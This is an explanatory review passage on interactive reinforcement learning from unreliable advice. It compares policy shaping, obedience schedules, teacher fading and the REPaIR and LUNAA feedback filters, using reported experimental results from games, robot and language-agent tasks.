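The two test games were a 5×5 Pac-Man with two food pellets and one ghost, and a 4×4 Frogger with two cars and two water hazards. Winning adds 500 points, losing subtracts 500, and each step subtracts 1. A person marked the optimal action in every state beforehand. A program used these marks to label each action with probability L, and each label was correct with probability C.

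Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that turn a label into a number, positive for "right" and negative for "wrong". *Action biasing* adds the stored number to the Q-value when the learner chooses an action. *Control sharing* sometimes picks the action with the best stored feedback. The third method is *reward shaping* without the potential-based form. In all three, the influence of feedback rises by a fixed step with each label and decays slowly between labels.

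The scores below are the reward gained over the baseline learner, as a share of the maximum possible.

| Method | Pac-Man, L = 1, C = 1 | Frogger, L = 1, C = 1 | Pac-Man, L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Frogger, L = 0.5, C = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

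Advise won clearly with perfect labels, and in Frogger with imperfect ones. In Pac-Man with imperfect labels, action biasing scored about twice as much as Advise. Reward shaping also scored slightly higher than Advise, but the difference was well within the noise. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing trusts feedback too much, but that the labels here were frequent enough for this excess trust to help steer the learner towards the goal.

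The experiments also included rare but perfect labels (L = 0.1, C = 1) and constant but nearly random ones (L = 1, C = 0.55). The published table mixes up these two conditions, listing the parameters for rare labels under "reduced consistency" and the other way round. The text attributes the worst scores to inconsistent labels, which suggests that the parameters were swapped rather than the headings. Either way, the lowest score for Advise in these conditions was −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.11, while control sharing fell to −2.87 in Pac-Man.

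Advise had an advantage in this comparison because it received the true value of C, while the experimenters tuned the other methods on perfect labels and did not retune them when the labels got worse. To see how much this mattered, they reran action biasing with labels worth 500 or 1,000 points. In Pac-Man, the 1,000-point setting beat the baseline at C = 0.8 but fell far below it at C = 0.55, where the best setting was to ignore the labels. Finding good settings for the other methods therefore requires knowing the quality of the labels, which Advise also requires.

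The settings for the other three methods also depend on the size of the task. On a 6×6 Frogger grid with four cars and 33,360 labelled states, with the same settings and C = 0.8, Advise still beat the baseline over 50,000 episodes. The other three had almost no effect because their influence decayed too fast for a game that takes longer to learn. C describes the adviser, so a designer doesn't need to change it for a bigger game.

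A learner that assumed C = 0.55 when the true value was 0.8 did no better than the baseline because, under the formula, each label multiplied the odds by 1.22 instead of 4. Assuming C = 1.0 makes a single net label decisive. This improved results in the small games, although a shorter account by Griffith and colleagues describes the gain as slight. A learner in a small game returns to the same states repeatedly, so later labels correct an early mistake. In a large game where most states get one label or none, a learner that assumes C = 1.0 would follow the adviser's mistakes in about a fifth of the labelled states.

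### Labels from people

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues replaced the program with 26 volunteers, who watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They all saw the same moves, so any difference in the results came from their labels. The learner had all the labels from the start, with C set at 0.7, and played 1,000 games.

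The experimenters also made a simulated teacher, or oracle, by training a learner until it always won. The oracle labelled a move "right" if it matched its own policy and "wrong" if it didn't, and gave no label in states it had never visited. The scores are the learner's average reward per game during training, on two boards:

| Teacher | Board 2 | Board 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 426 | 354 |
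| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The researchers had expected the oracle to do better than the human labels, but it did worse. The published margins of error for the human labels, about ±1 on board 2 and ±4 on board 3, are too narrow because they treat 780 training runs as independent when the runs came from only 26 people. Even if all the variation came from differences between the teachers, the margins would widen only to about ±6 and ±22, and the human labels would still be ahead.

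The oracle lost because it knew only one winning strategy and labelled moves in the video "wrong" when they belonged to another. Cederborg and colleagues used the version of the formula that allows several good actions per state, which gives an unlabelled action a probability of 0.5. One "wrong" at C = 0.7 lowers the winning move to 0.3, while an unlabelled move into the ghost stays at 0.5, so the label steers the learner away from a win without showing it what to do instead. The oracle's labels probably still helped because they were right when only one move would escape the ghost.

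People approved of several strategies, and Cederborg and colleagues suggest this may be why people got better results. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, tested this idea on small grids, where they could list every optimal policy. On one grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and pits lined one of them. The learner reached near-optimal reward after about 177 episodes when the teacher approved of both routes, after about 109 when the teacher approved only of the route past the pits, and sooner still when the teacher approved only of the safe route.

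Knowing only one good policy doesn't in itself make an oracle less useful, and it can help by narrowing the learner's search. But the two oracles worked under different conditions. Sahni and colleagues' teachers labelled the learner's own moves during training, so a learner that left the approved route soon tried the approved move and was told it was right. Cederborg's oracle could only label moves shown in the videos, and in many states the videos may never have shown the move it would have approved.

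The instructions also affected the quality of the labels. The volunteers stayed silent on about 30% of the moves. When the experimenters told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, the scores from their labels fell to 447 and 371, about the same as the oracle's. The learner used C = 0.7 throughout, so changing one sentence of the instructions can make a fixed C wrong.

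The labels also depend on how well the learner has been doing. In an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a virtual dog whose behaviour the experimenters had programmed in advance. The dog behaved badly, passably or well for the first two episodes. On the first step of the last episode, people tended to give positive feedback if the dog had behaved badly before and negative feedback otherwise.

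Advise assumes that a label depends only on the state, the action and a random error. If people praise a mediocre action as an improvement and later criticise it because the learner can do better, the early praise still counts in the action's favour. An action with ten early "right" labels needs ten "wrong" ones to bring its net count back to zero.

### When the same mistake repeats

The formula multiplies the odds once for every label, as if the labels were independent. If the adviser gives ten "right" labels to a wrong action at C = 0.8, the odds in its favour are 4^10, or about a million to one. If all ten come from one misunderstanding, they give no more evidence than a single label, and the odds should be 4 to 1. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again.

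When an adviser labels the learner's own moves, false praise also reinforces itself. With four equally likely actions and C = 0.8, one false "right" raises the chance of the praised action from 25% to 57%, a second to 84%, and a third to 96%. The learner then takes that action almost every time and receives more praise for it. False criticism of the best action is less dangerous if the adviser is otherwise honest, because the learner switches to other actions, which the adviser also labels "wrong", until the best action looks no worse than the rest.

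Reward can outweigh the labels if a mistake loses enough points. For a softmax learner with C = 0.8 and the temperature of 1.5 from Cederborg and colleagues' experiments, one net label offsets a Q-value gap of about 2 points, and ten offset about 21. A move that loses a game of Pac-Man lowers the score by hundreds of points, so the learner soon stops making it regardless of the labels. But if a detour loses only 10 points, five false labels are enough to cancel the gap. The Q-value gap stops growing once the learner has learned it, while the count of false labels keeps rising for as long as the adviser keeps making the mistake.

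An anonymous reviewer of the original work raised a related worry, that expert animal trainers deliberately give inconsistent feedback. They reward a rat for approaching a chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that Advise only guides exploration, and that the learner's own values should produce the right behaviour once the feedback subsides. This is partly true, because the labels never enter the Q-values, and a designer can remove them after training and act on the Q-values alone. But the formula itself doesn't reduce the label counts when the feedback stops, and removing the labels helps only in states where the learner has tried the better action often enough to know its value.

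One simple protection is to cap the count. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues cap it at 50 in either direction, but only to prevent numerical overflow, and at C = 0.8 their cap allows odds of about 10^30 to one. A cap of 3 would limit the odds produced by a repeated mistake to 64 to 1. But at C = 0.55 the same cap would limit the learner's confidence to 0.646, no matter how many honest labels it collected. The learner can't tell from the labels alone whether a long run of agreement is accumulated evidence or one repeated error. Their filter, REPaIR, therefore revises labels according to reward before policy shaping uses them.

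### Deep Policy Shaping

Counting labels state by state stops working when the state is a set of continuous measurements, because the learner hardly ever returns to exactly the same one. Deep Policy Shaping replaces the counts with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs, for each action, the probability y that the action is optimal. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, build C into the training of this network. The probability of a "right" label is

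y × C + (1 − y) × (1 − C)

and training adjusts the network to make the labels it received as probable as possible.

At C = 0.8 this expression stays between 0.2 and 0.8, so no label can be very surprising. If the network gives an action a 1% probability of being optimal and the action is then labeled "right", the label pulls the network's output only about a thirtieth as hard as it would at C = 1. This protects the network from isolated errors, but it also slows correction when the network is confident and wrong, because correct labels pull just as weakly.

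Wei and colleagues also force every output into a band around 0.5 that narrows during training, because they expect the network to overfit to noisy labels. When the band runs from 0.25 to 0.75, the feedback can favour one action over another by at most 3 to 1, however many labels agree. That limit would have prevented the million-to-one odds, but narrowing the band weakens good advice as well as bad. In the runs, the band took between roughly 23,000 and 230,000 steps to halve.

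They tested the method on Reacher, a simulated two-joint robot arm that earns a reward only when its tip is very close to a target. A previously trained learner supplied the labels for the first 10,000 steps, and the experimenters flipped 0%, 25% or 40% of them at random. The rivals were a baseline learner with no feedback and DQN-TAMER, which trains a network to predict the adviser's feedback and mixes the prediction into the choice of action. The first results are averages over 100 randomly chosen settings, since a designer working with real people could rarely afford to tune. They show the change in total reward during training compared with the baseline:

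| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping | DQN-TAMER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% |

Only the +16% and the −6% differ significantly from the baseline. With the best of ten settings instead of the average, Deep Policy Shaping gained about 15% at 75% correct labels, while DQN-TAMER gained 1%. At 60%, tuned DQN-TAMER was slightly ahead, but not significantly.

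With noisy labels, the method's main advantage was that it did little harm without tuning. But the experimenters always set C to the true share of correct labels and flipped labels at random across all states and actions, which is the kind of error the formula assumes. *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2021) leaves a mismatched C to future work. A neural network may also do worse than a table when errors cluster. Correct labels in neighbouring states can offset a random error, but if the adviser is wrong throughout a region, the network will learn the mistake and apply it to unlabelled states there.

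### Estimating C during learning

A learner can also estimate C by comparing the labels with its own experience. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, start from the learner's current probability that an action is best. Suppose this is 90%, and the adviser has given the action eight "right" labels and two "wrong" ones. If the action is best, 80% of the labels were correct, and if it isn't, 20% were. The first estimate of C is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The learner then uses this C to recalculate the probability that the action is best, which rises because most labels were "right". It repeats the two steps until the estimate of C settles near 0.8.

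With an untrained learner, the same calculation underestimates C for an honest adviser. A flat policy over four actions gives the praised action a 25% chance of being best, so the first estimate of C is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. Further rounds push it down to about 0.2, and the learner treats the adviser's labels as mostly wrong. Yamagata and colleagues avoid this by averaging the estimates over states, with a weight that depends on the number of labels and the size of the Q-values. The Q-values start at zero, so a state has no weight until the learner has some experience of reward there. The overall estimate starts at 0.5, at which labels have no effect, so the learner also ignores good advice until it has some experience of reward to compare the advice with.

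They tested this on the small Pac-Man game, with labels on a fifth of the steps and 200 runs per condition. After the learner estimated C, an adviser who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time. When they fixed C at 0.8 regardless of its true value, performance suffered severely. With eight advisers whose consistency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates all converged on the true values, and the learner did better than with a fixed C or with no advice.

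A designer with good information about an adviser should use it, because a learner that has to estimate C can do worse than one given the right value. The learner in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) keeps a probability distribution over C instead of a single estimate, so that a few labels don't make it too sure of an adviser. In Pac-Man, with true values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, it did well every time, while a learner with C fixed at 0.8 did poorly whenever that was wrong. But the fixed learner got the best result of all when the true value was 0.8.

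Erskine and colleagues also let the learner choose what to ask about. After each episode, it requests labels for the actions whose value it is most unsure of, given its experience and the labels so far. In Pac-Man, with four simulated advisers of differing quality, the area under the learning curve (a larger area means faster learning) was 547 without feedback, 632 with labels on randomly chosen actions and 661 with labels on the uncertain ones. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a virtual adult's blood sugar was in the target range 61%, 80% and 89% of the time under the same three conditions. Choosing uncertain actions should also keep the label counts from growing large, because the learner stops asking about an action once it is confident. However, it also stops asking if a repeated error made it confident.

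All these methods estimate one C per adviser and apply it everywhere. The adviser who is wrong only in four of the cup robot's sixteen cells has an average accuracy of 0.75. Even if a method estimates that average perfectly, each label multiplies the odds by 3, so ten false labels in one of the four bad cells still give odds of 59,049 to 1 for the wrong action.

Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for groups of states, to detect an adviser who is unreliable only in certain situations. An estimate for a single state would come too late, because by the time the learner knows which action is best there, it no longer needs the adviser. Grouping could help if the adviser is similarly unreliable across the group, since the learner could then use its experience in one state to judge how far to trust labels in the others.

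## Following action advice with a fixed or falling probability

A learner that estimates C has to compare the advice with its own experience. A simpler defence, which doesn't require estimating C, is to follow only some of the suggestions. The designer decides in advance how many.

### Following a fixed share of the advice

*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) calls the share of suggestions a learner follows its *obedience*, O. At O = 1 the learner follows every suggestion, and at O = 0 it follows none and is the baseline learner. In the paper's simulation, a robot has to wipe both halves of a table, moving a cup out of the way. It receives a reward of 1 for finishing and −0.01 for each step. A mistake, such as wiping where the cup stands, earns −1 and ends the episode. The adviser, a learner trained earlier on the same task, made a suggestion on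 a quarter of the steps.

The results, averaged over 100 learners, depended heavily on how often the adviser was right. At C = 0.95, fully obedient learners did about as well as learners with perfect advice. At C = 0.8, they did about as well as learners with no advice. More frequent advice didn't make up for lower quality, and at C = 0.75 reward tended to fall slightly as the adviser spoke more often.

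A few errors matter so much partly because the task is long and many wrong actions end the episode at once. Cleaning the table takes at least thirteen actions. With suggestions on a quarter of the steps, the chance of at least one wrong suggestion in thirteen steps is 15% at C = 0.95 and 49% at C = 0.8.

Lower obedience protected the learner from bad advice. When C was low, learners with O = 0.25 did much better than fully obedient ones. When the advice was perfect, learners with O = 0.25 still did much better than the baseline, but not as well as fully obedient ones.

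A little arithmetic shows what this setting can and can't do. Suppose the learner, left to itself, picks the right action in some state with probability p. When it receives a suggestion there, its chance of acting correctly is

O × C + (1 − O) × p

An untrained learner choosing at random among the robot's seven actions has p = 0.14. A trained one that explores on 10% of its steps has p = 0.91. With an adviser at C = 0.75, the chances are:

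| Obedience | Untrained learner | Trained learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.91 |

Always following the advice is best while C is greater than p, and never following it is best afterwards. A probability in between is never the best choice at either stage. It is a compromise for a designer who doesn't know which stage the learner is in, but it makes the learner reject good and bad suggestions at the same rate. The switch also happens at different times in different states, which a single probability for the whole task can't account for.

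### Always following the advice

Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, report that a learner that follows advice only with some probability frustrates its teachers, because it seems to disregard them. Their algorithm always follows advice. It treats spoken advice such as "right" like a push on a moving object, so the learner keeps going right for a set number of steps. The learner also stores the advice for every state it passes through during those steps, unless the state already has some, and follows it again on later visits until the person says something different.

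In a grid game about rescuing an injured person from a radiation leak, two tips lasting five steps each, "down" and then "right", were enough for the learner to finish every episode in ten steps. When a simulated adviser spoke at random on 20% of the steps, learners whose tips lasted five steps started out better than learners whose tips lasted one step but ended up worse. A tip to go right would carry the learner into a cell beside a wall, where it stored "right" and then walked into the wall repeatedly. Reward couldn't correct this, because the learner uses its own values only in states without a stored tip.

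Krening and Feigh argue that a person who saw this would quickly correct it. In their study, 24 people trained this learner and one that used policy shaping. The participants found the first learner less frustrating and more intelligent, and it earned more reward. However, the policy-shaping learner received praise and criticism instead of directions, so the form of the advice may explain some of the difference.

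Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, also train a learner to obey advice, rewarding it for following advice correctly, for example by heading for a waypoint (an intermediate point on the route). A coach then guides it through a new task, and a second policy that receives no advice learns to copy its actions. To test this second stage, the researchers replaced a share of the waypoints in a maze with points from neighbouring grid cells. Replacing a large share significantly hurt the final policy. The copying step uses no reward, so it cannot correct a detour that the coach caused. Watkins and colleagues say this noise may be unrealistically bad, since a real teacher would probably notice that the learner was stuck.

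### Trying each tip a set number of times

A learner can follow advice fully at first and later choose actions based on reward. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, built such a learner for a version of the video game Mario Bros. A person gives one action for each kind of object, such as "jump right" for a coin. For example, the learner follows the tip the first 25 times a coin appears in a particular position relative to Mario, apart from its usual random exploration. A very large placeholder value forces this choice while the learner updates the real Q-values from the results. The learner then deletes the placeholder and relies on experience.

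Each position has its own count, so a tip about a situation the learner first meets late in training still gets its full trial. This is an advantage over a schedule based on training time. The learner also works out where a general tip applies. Told to jump right at Goombas (small walking enemies), it learned to do so when the enemy was a moderate distance to the right, but not when the enemy was overhead.

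To test recovery, one of the researchers wrote adversarial advice meant to minimise the learner's reward. After 400 rounds of training, learners with adversarial advice fell into chasms in about 34% of encounters, the same as learners with no advice. With the best advice from the study's five participants, the figure was about 16%. The adversarial advice therefore did no lasting harm, while the good advice still helped long after a short trial. The baseline was easy to match, though, because the learner's description of the game left out Mario's speed, so even without advice it couldn't distinguish a fast approach to a chasm from a slow one.

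Mediocre advice could be harder to recover from than adversarial advice. Suppose every untried action starts with a Q-value of 0. A harmful advised action soon has a negative value, so once the trial ends, the learner prefers any untried action. If the advised action is worth 5 and the best action is worth 10, the advised action keeps a positive value, and the learner keeps choosing it until random exploration has tried the better action often enough. Krening and colleagues saw this pattern when a coin was up and to the right of Mario.

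The number of tries also stays the same whatever happens during the trial. At the learning rate of 0.1 in these experiments, 25 tries move a Q-value 93% of the way to a constant result, which is plenty for a close comparison. Far fewer would be enough if the tip kills Mario every time, but the learner still completes all 25 in every position. The learner judges each tip separately, so a person who is wrong about chasms can still be useful about coins, but eight bad tips in a row don't make it any quicker to drop the ninth.

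### Obeying less with experience

Many methods reduce obedience gradually instead. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* explains why. A learner that stores advice can protect itself from wrong advice by either identifying it or discarding all advice after a time. Bignold and colleagues choose to discard it, arguing that judging a piece of advice requires a full solution to the problem, and a designer who has one doesn't need a learner. This overstates the difficulty. To reject a tip, a learner only has to find a better action in the states where the tip applies, as Mario did above the chasm.

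Their method, *probabilistic policy reuse*, follows stored advice with a probability that falls over time, and otherwise uses the learner's own policy. In *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2021), the probability starts at 80%. The speed of the fall matters a great deal. Suppose the learner visits a state with a wrong tip once per episode, and that another state, where the tip is good, first comes up after 100 episodes:

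| Fall in obedience per episode | Times the learner follows the wrong tip, on average | Chance of following the good tip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 16 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 80 | 29% |

The fading weight in policy-invariant explicit shaping involves the same trade-off between repeating a mistake and losing a good tip.

Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, tested a schedule with people whose advice was sure to be partly wrong. A robot arm had to sort objects into two boxes by weight. The robot could sense the weight, but the people saw only the objects' colors, orange or blue, which were unrelated to the correct box. They could usefully tell the robot to go to an object and pick it up, but they could only guess which box it belonged in.

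The robot's *self-confidence* β is the probability that it follows its own Q-values instead of a model of what people have advised. It is also the probability that the robot objects when a person suggests an action it rates as inferior. β stays at 0 for the first several episodes and then rises by 0.2 per episode until it reaches 1. In simulation, random advice about the boxes slowed learning, but with the rising self-confidence the robot did slightly better than when it learned alone. The simulated people accepted every objection.

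Twenty people, most with little or no experience of robots, then trained the arm for 20 episodes in each of two modes. A robot learning alone needed a median of 16.5 episodes to reach the maximum reward. It needed 12 when people could veto actions and suggest others, and 11 when they could veto actions and rate them afterwards. Self-confidence rose in both modes, so these results don't separate its effect from the effect of the useful advice about picking things up.

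Only eight of the twenty people accepted all the robot's objections. Six refused more than 60% of them, and one refused them all. Some turned down an objection once or twice to see whether the robot had been right, and trusted it after that. Others resented it, and one wrote, "I feel, you want to force your opinion on me". The person had the final say, so a robot that had learned the correct policy could still put objects in the wrong box. The scores above don't include these mistakes, because the researchers tested the learned policy in simulated runs without the person.

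Koert and colleagues set the timing by hand to match the average number of episodes the robot needed to learn a reasonable policy, which a designer wouldn't know for a new task. The same β discounted both the good advice about picking up objects and the guesses about boxes. This did little damage in a task with twelve states, where the robot had probably learned to pick things up before β rose. The researchers suggested making self-confidence depend on the state but did not test this.

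### When to stop

Researchers who train learners with a more capable or experienced model still choose by hand when to stop using the teacher, and their choices differ. *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the teacher's advice to zero by the midpoint of training. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) lets the teacher take some of the learner's turns, with a probability that falls to zero 80% of the way through training. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026), the best of four schedules stopped using the teacher about two-thirds of the way through. Reward levelled off early when the teacher's weight was constant, and a much stronger weight at the start held reward down. Fading the weight until the last step did worse than stopping sooner.

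The best schedule also depends on the teacher. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, trained language models to carry out household tasks, shop online and run simulated science experiments. The teacher is a smaller model already trained on the task. An extra term in training pushes the learner towards text to which the teacher assigns high probability, rather than having the teacher suggest actions directly. The weight on that term plays the role of obedience. The table gives average success rates for the same learner with a weaker and a stronger teacher, whose own success rates were 40.89% and 50.78%.

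| Weight on the teacher | Weaker teacher | Stronger teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.97% | 52.97% |
| Constant | 39.11% | 51.20% |
| Preset fade | 49.69% | 61.20% |
| Fade as the learner catches up | 64.84% | 64.74% |

The preset fade scored 8 points higher than learning alone when the advice came from the stronger teacher and 3 points lower when it came from the weaker one. Each figure comes from repeated tests of a single trained model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

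The last row sets the weight by comparing scores instead of by elapsed time. The weight is 1 minus the learner's recent score divided by the teacher's score, with a minimum of zero. If the teacher scores 60 and the learner 15, the weight is 0.75. Once the learner catches up, it stops using the teacher permanently. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues gave the same teacher to successively stronger learners, and its help shrank and then turned into harm as they overtook it. This is the change from C > p to C < p in the obedience formula, and comparing scores lets the designer find it without guessing when it will happen.

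The comparison works only if the designer can measure the teacher's performance, which rules out most human advisers. It also uses one average for the whole task, so a learner that overtakes its teacher on the easy parts can lose the teacher's advice before reaching the hard ones. Cruz and colleagues had proposed letting the probability of following advice rise again when the learner enters unfamiliar situations and its reward drops, but left this for future work.

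## Estimating trust from how episodes turn out

An average score for the whole task doesn't show where advice is good and where it is bad. A learner can instead keep a record for each action in each state, and judge the advice about that action by the total reward of the episodes that included it. If an adviser is wrong in four cells of the cup robot's table, the learner then trusts the adviser less only in those four. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used this idea in REPaIR, a filter that keeps, reverses or discards the adviser's "right" and "wrong" labels before they reach the learning method.

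### The best total so far

Every move earns −1, so the reward for a single step is no use for judging a label. REPaIR therefore waits until the episode ends and adds up the rewards. For each action in each state, it remembers the highest total of any episode that included the action. Call this number B. It then places each action on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (B − lowest B on record) / (highest B on record − lowest B on record)

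Trust in a "right" label equals the score, and trust in a "wrong" label equals 1 minus the score. The filter keeps a label if its trust reaches an upper threshold, reverses it if its trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it otherwise.

Suppose the cup robot's best episode so far took three moves and a grasp, for a total of 97, and the lowest B on record is −25. The scale is then 122 points long:

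| Best episode that included the move | B | Trust in "right" | Trust in "wrong" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three moves, then the cup | 97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus a step away and a step back | 95 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Two moves, then a missed grasp | −12 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Fifteen moves, then a missed grasp | −25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues set the thresholds at 0 and 0.95 on the robot, so the filter discarded most labels unless the evidence was nearly conclusive. For policy shaping in simulation, they used 0.05 and 0.35, which keeps far more labels.

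The learner's own mistakes lower the best total for good advice less than they lower the average. Early in training, the learner usually follows a good move with several bad ones, so the average total is low. The best total is high if the rest of even one episode went well.

For the same reason, one good episode can make bad advice look correct. The second row of the table shows a move away from the cup, which lost the learner only two points because it came straight back. If the adviser wrongly praises this move, the filter keeps the praise under either pair of thresholds. If the adviser correctly criticises it, trust in the criticism is 0.02, so the filter discards the label under the robot's thresholds and turns it into praise under the simulation's.

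A detour is a small mistake, but a lucky win can also make the filter trust praise for a much worse action. If an action wins the episode 5% of the time and loses it otherwise, the chance of at least one win in 20 tries is 64%. B never falls, so after the first win, losses don't count and the filter permanently trusts praise for the action. Actions always had the same result in Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' simulated task, so their tests did not include this kind of luck.

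The filter does worse with good advice that the learner hasn't yet managed to use. Suppose the learner has reached the cup from the east side of the table but never from the west, where its best total is −25. If a label correctly marks a move towards the cup from the west as "right", the filter gives the label a trust of 0 and reverses it. The reversed label steers the learner away from that move. The filter recalculates trust in a label only after an episode that includes the move, so the error lasts until the learner tries the move again and the episode goes well.

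Before the first success, the scores don't show which actions are good. Every total lies between −25 and −10, and moves towards the cup and away from it appear in the same failed episodes, yet the formula still stretches the totals to fill the range from 0 to 1. Grasping at once and missing scores 1, because it wastes no moves and so earns −10, the best total a failure can have. If that grasp is correctly labelled "wrong", the label gets a trust of 0 and is reversed to "right", even under the robot's cautious thresholds. The first success raises the top of the scale to about 97, which lowers the missed grasp's score to about 0.12.

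### Filling two bins

The main test was a simulated task with sixteen objects, in which the learner had to put four into one bin and two into another and then declare the task finished. Declaring at the right moment earned a reward of 100, declaring at the wrong one brought a penalty of 10, and every other action brought a penalty of 1. The labels were correct in a randomly chosen share of the states, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20, and wrong in the rest, so the errors were systematic.

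Kessler Faulkner and colleagues added the filter to policy shaping and to versions of control sharing and action biasing, two of the methods that Griffith and colleagues had compared with Advise. They fixed each method's trust setting at 0.8 with the filter and tried ten values between 0 and 1 without it, to represent a designer who doesn't know how reliable the adviser is. Each condition ran for 100 episodes and 30 trials. The table shows how many of the ten unfiltered settings the filtered version significantly beat or lost to.

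| States with correct labels | Control sharing | Action biasing | Policy shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | beat 7, lost to 2 | beat 7, lost to 2 | beat 5, lost to 4 |
| 20% | beat 7, lost to 2 | beat 7, lost to 1 | beat 6, lost to 0 |
| 40% | beat 8, lost to 0 | beat 10, lost to 0 | beat 10, lost to 0 |
| 60% | beat 0, lost to 4 | beat 3, lost to 4 | beat 5, lost to 3 |
| 80% | beat 0, lost to 4 | beat 3, lost to 3 | beat 5, lost to 2 |
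| 100% | beat 3, lost to 5 | beat 1, lost to 6 | beat 6, lost to 3 |

The paper's main result is that the filter matched or improved performance in 83% of cases for control sharing, 83% for action biasing and 100% for policy shaping. Each case is one of the six rows, and it counts as matched or improved if the filtered version did at least as well as most of the ten settings. This standard is generous, since control sharing passes at 60% and 80% even though the filter beat none of the settings and lost to four.

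The filter helped most when most labels were wrong, but in those cases it mainly undid harm from the advice, which the learner could have avoided by taking no advice. When labels were correct in 40% of states or fewer, none of the three filtered methods beat the baseline learner. Filtered policy shaping and action biasing beat it at 60% and above, and filtered control sharing did so at 80% and above.

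Kessler Faulkner and colleagues explain the losses under perfect feedback by noting that a learner benefits most from such feedback when it trusts it fully. The thresholds used for action biasing, 0 and 0.95, add to the losses. With these settings, the filter discarded correct praise until the praised action had been part of a nearly perfect episode, by which time the learner needed the praise less.

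The comparison also unfairly favours the filter. Control sharing and action biasing normally defend against bad advice by trusting the adviser less as training goes on. In this test, trust fell by only 0.01% per episode, or about 1% over the whole run, so this defence had almost no effect.

On the real robot, with camera feedback, the experimenters compared filtered policy shaping with two unfiltered versions over five runs of 40 episodes each. The area under the learning curve was 1,788 with the filter. Without it, the area was 1,680 at C = 0.8 and 1,027 at C = 0.2, a setting at which the learner reverses the labels. The differences were not significant (p = 0.44), so the experiment showed that the filter works on hardware but not that it improves learning.

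A designer who uses REPaIR doesn't need to know how reliable the adviser is, but does have to choose the two thresholds. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues argue that these depend only on the task and the learning method. That is an improvement if the designer can test the thresholds in a simulator first, though the upper one ranged from 0.35 to 0.95 within a single task.

### Judging suggestions as well as labels

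Kessler Faulkner and colleagues deliberately limited REPaIR to evaluative feedback, because the learner can compare a label with the reward before using it but would follow a bad suggestion the first time it came up. People like giving suggestions, though, and Scherf, Turan and Koert adapted the method to handle them in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, LUNAA (2022), gives each suggestion three scores between 0 and 1.

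One is REPaIR's score for the advised action, which they call retrospective optimality. Another is consistency. The learner stores the last ten suggestions for each state and calculates

consistency = max(0, (share of suggestions for this action − 0.5) / 0.5)

If seven of the ten suggestions agree, the score is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. If all ten agree, it is 1. A mistake that the adviser repeats every time therefore scores 1, as does any suggestion the learner has received only once. If an adviser knows two equally good routes and suggests "north" five times and "east" five times, both suggestions score 0.

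The third score measures how certain the adviser seems, based on how long they take to answer and how much their face moves while they decide. Only this score could expose a bad suggestion in the first episode, before the learner has any rewards or earlier advice to compare it with.

LUNAA takes the lowest of the three scores as its trust in the suggestion. Suppose nine of ten suggestions agree (0.8) and the advised action has been part of a nearly perfect episode (0.95), but the adviser hesitated (0.3). Trust is then 0.3, so the learner rejects the suggestion 70% of the time. Averaging the scores would have given 0.68. Taking the minimum is cautious, because one low score is enough to make the learner reject a good suggestion, however high the other two are.

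The learner also has a self-confidence value that rises with time, like the robot in the earlier study by Koert, Kircher and colleagues. It rejects a suggestion with a probability equal to the larger of self-confidence and 1 minus trust. The three scores can therefore make the learner drop advice sooner than rising self-confidence alone would, but they can't make it keep advice for longer. Once self-confidence reaches 1, the learner ignores even advice with perfect scores.

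### One bad cell

Scherf and colleagues tested LUNAA on a four-by-five grid. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for stepping into a fire, and −1 for any other step. For the first 20 episodes, a simulated adviser gave suggestions that were correct in every cell but one. They compared LUNAA with a learner that used only the time schedule and with a baseline learner, over 100 repetitions.

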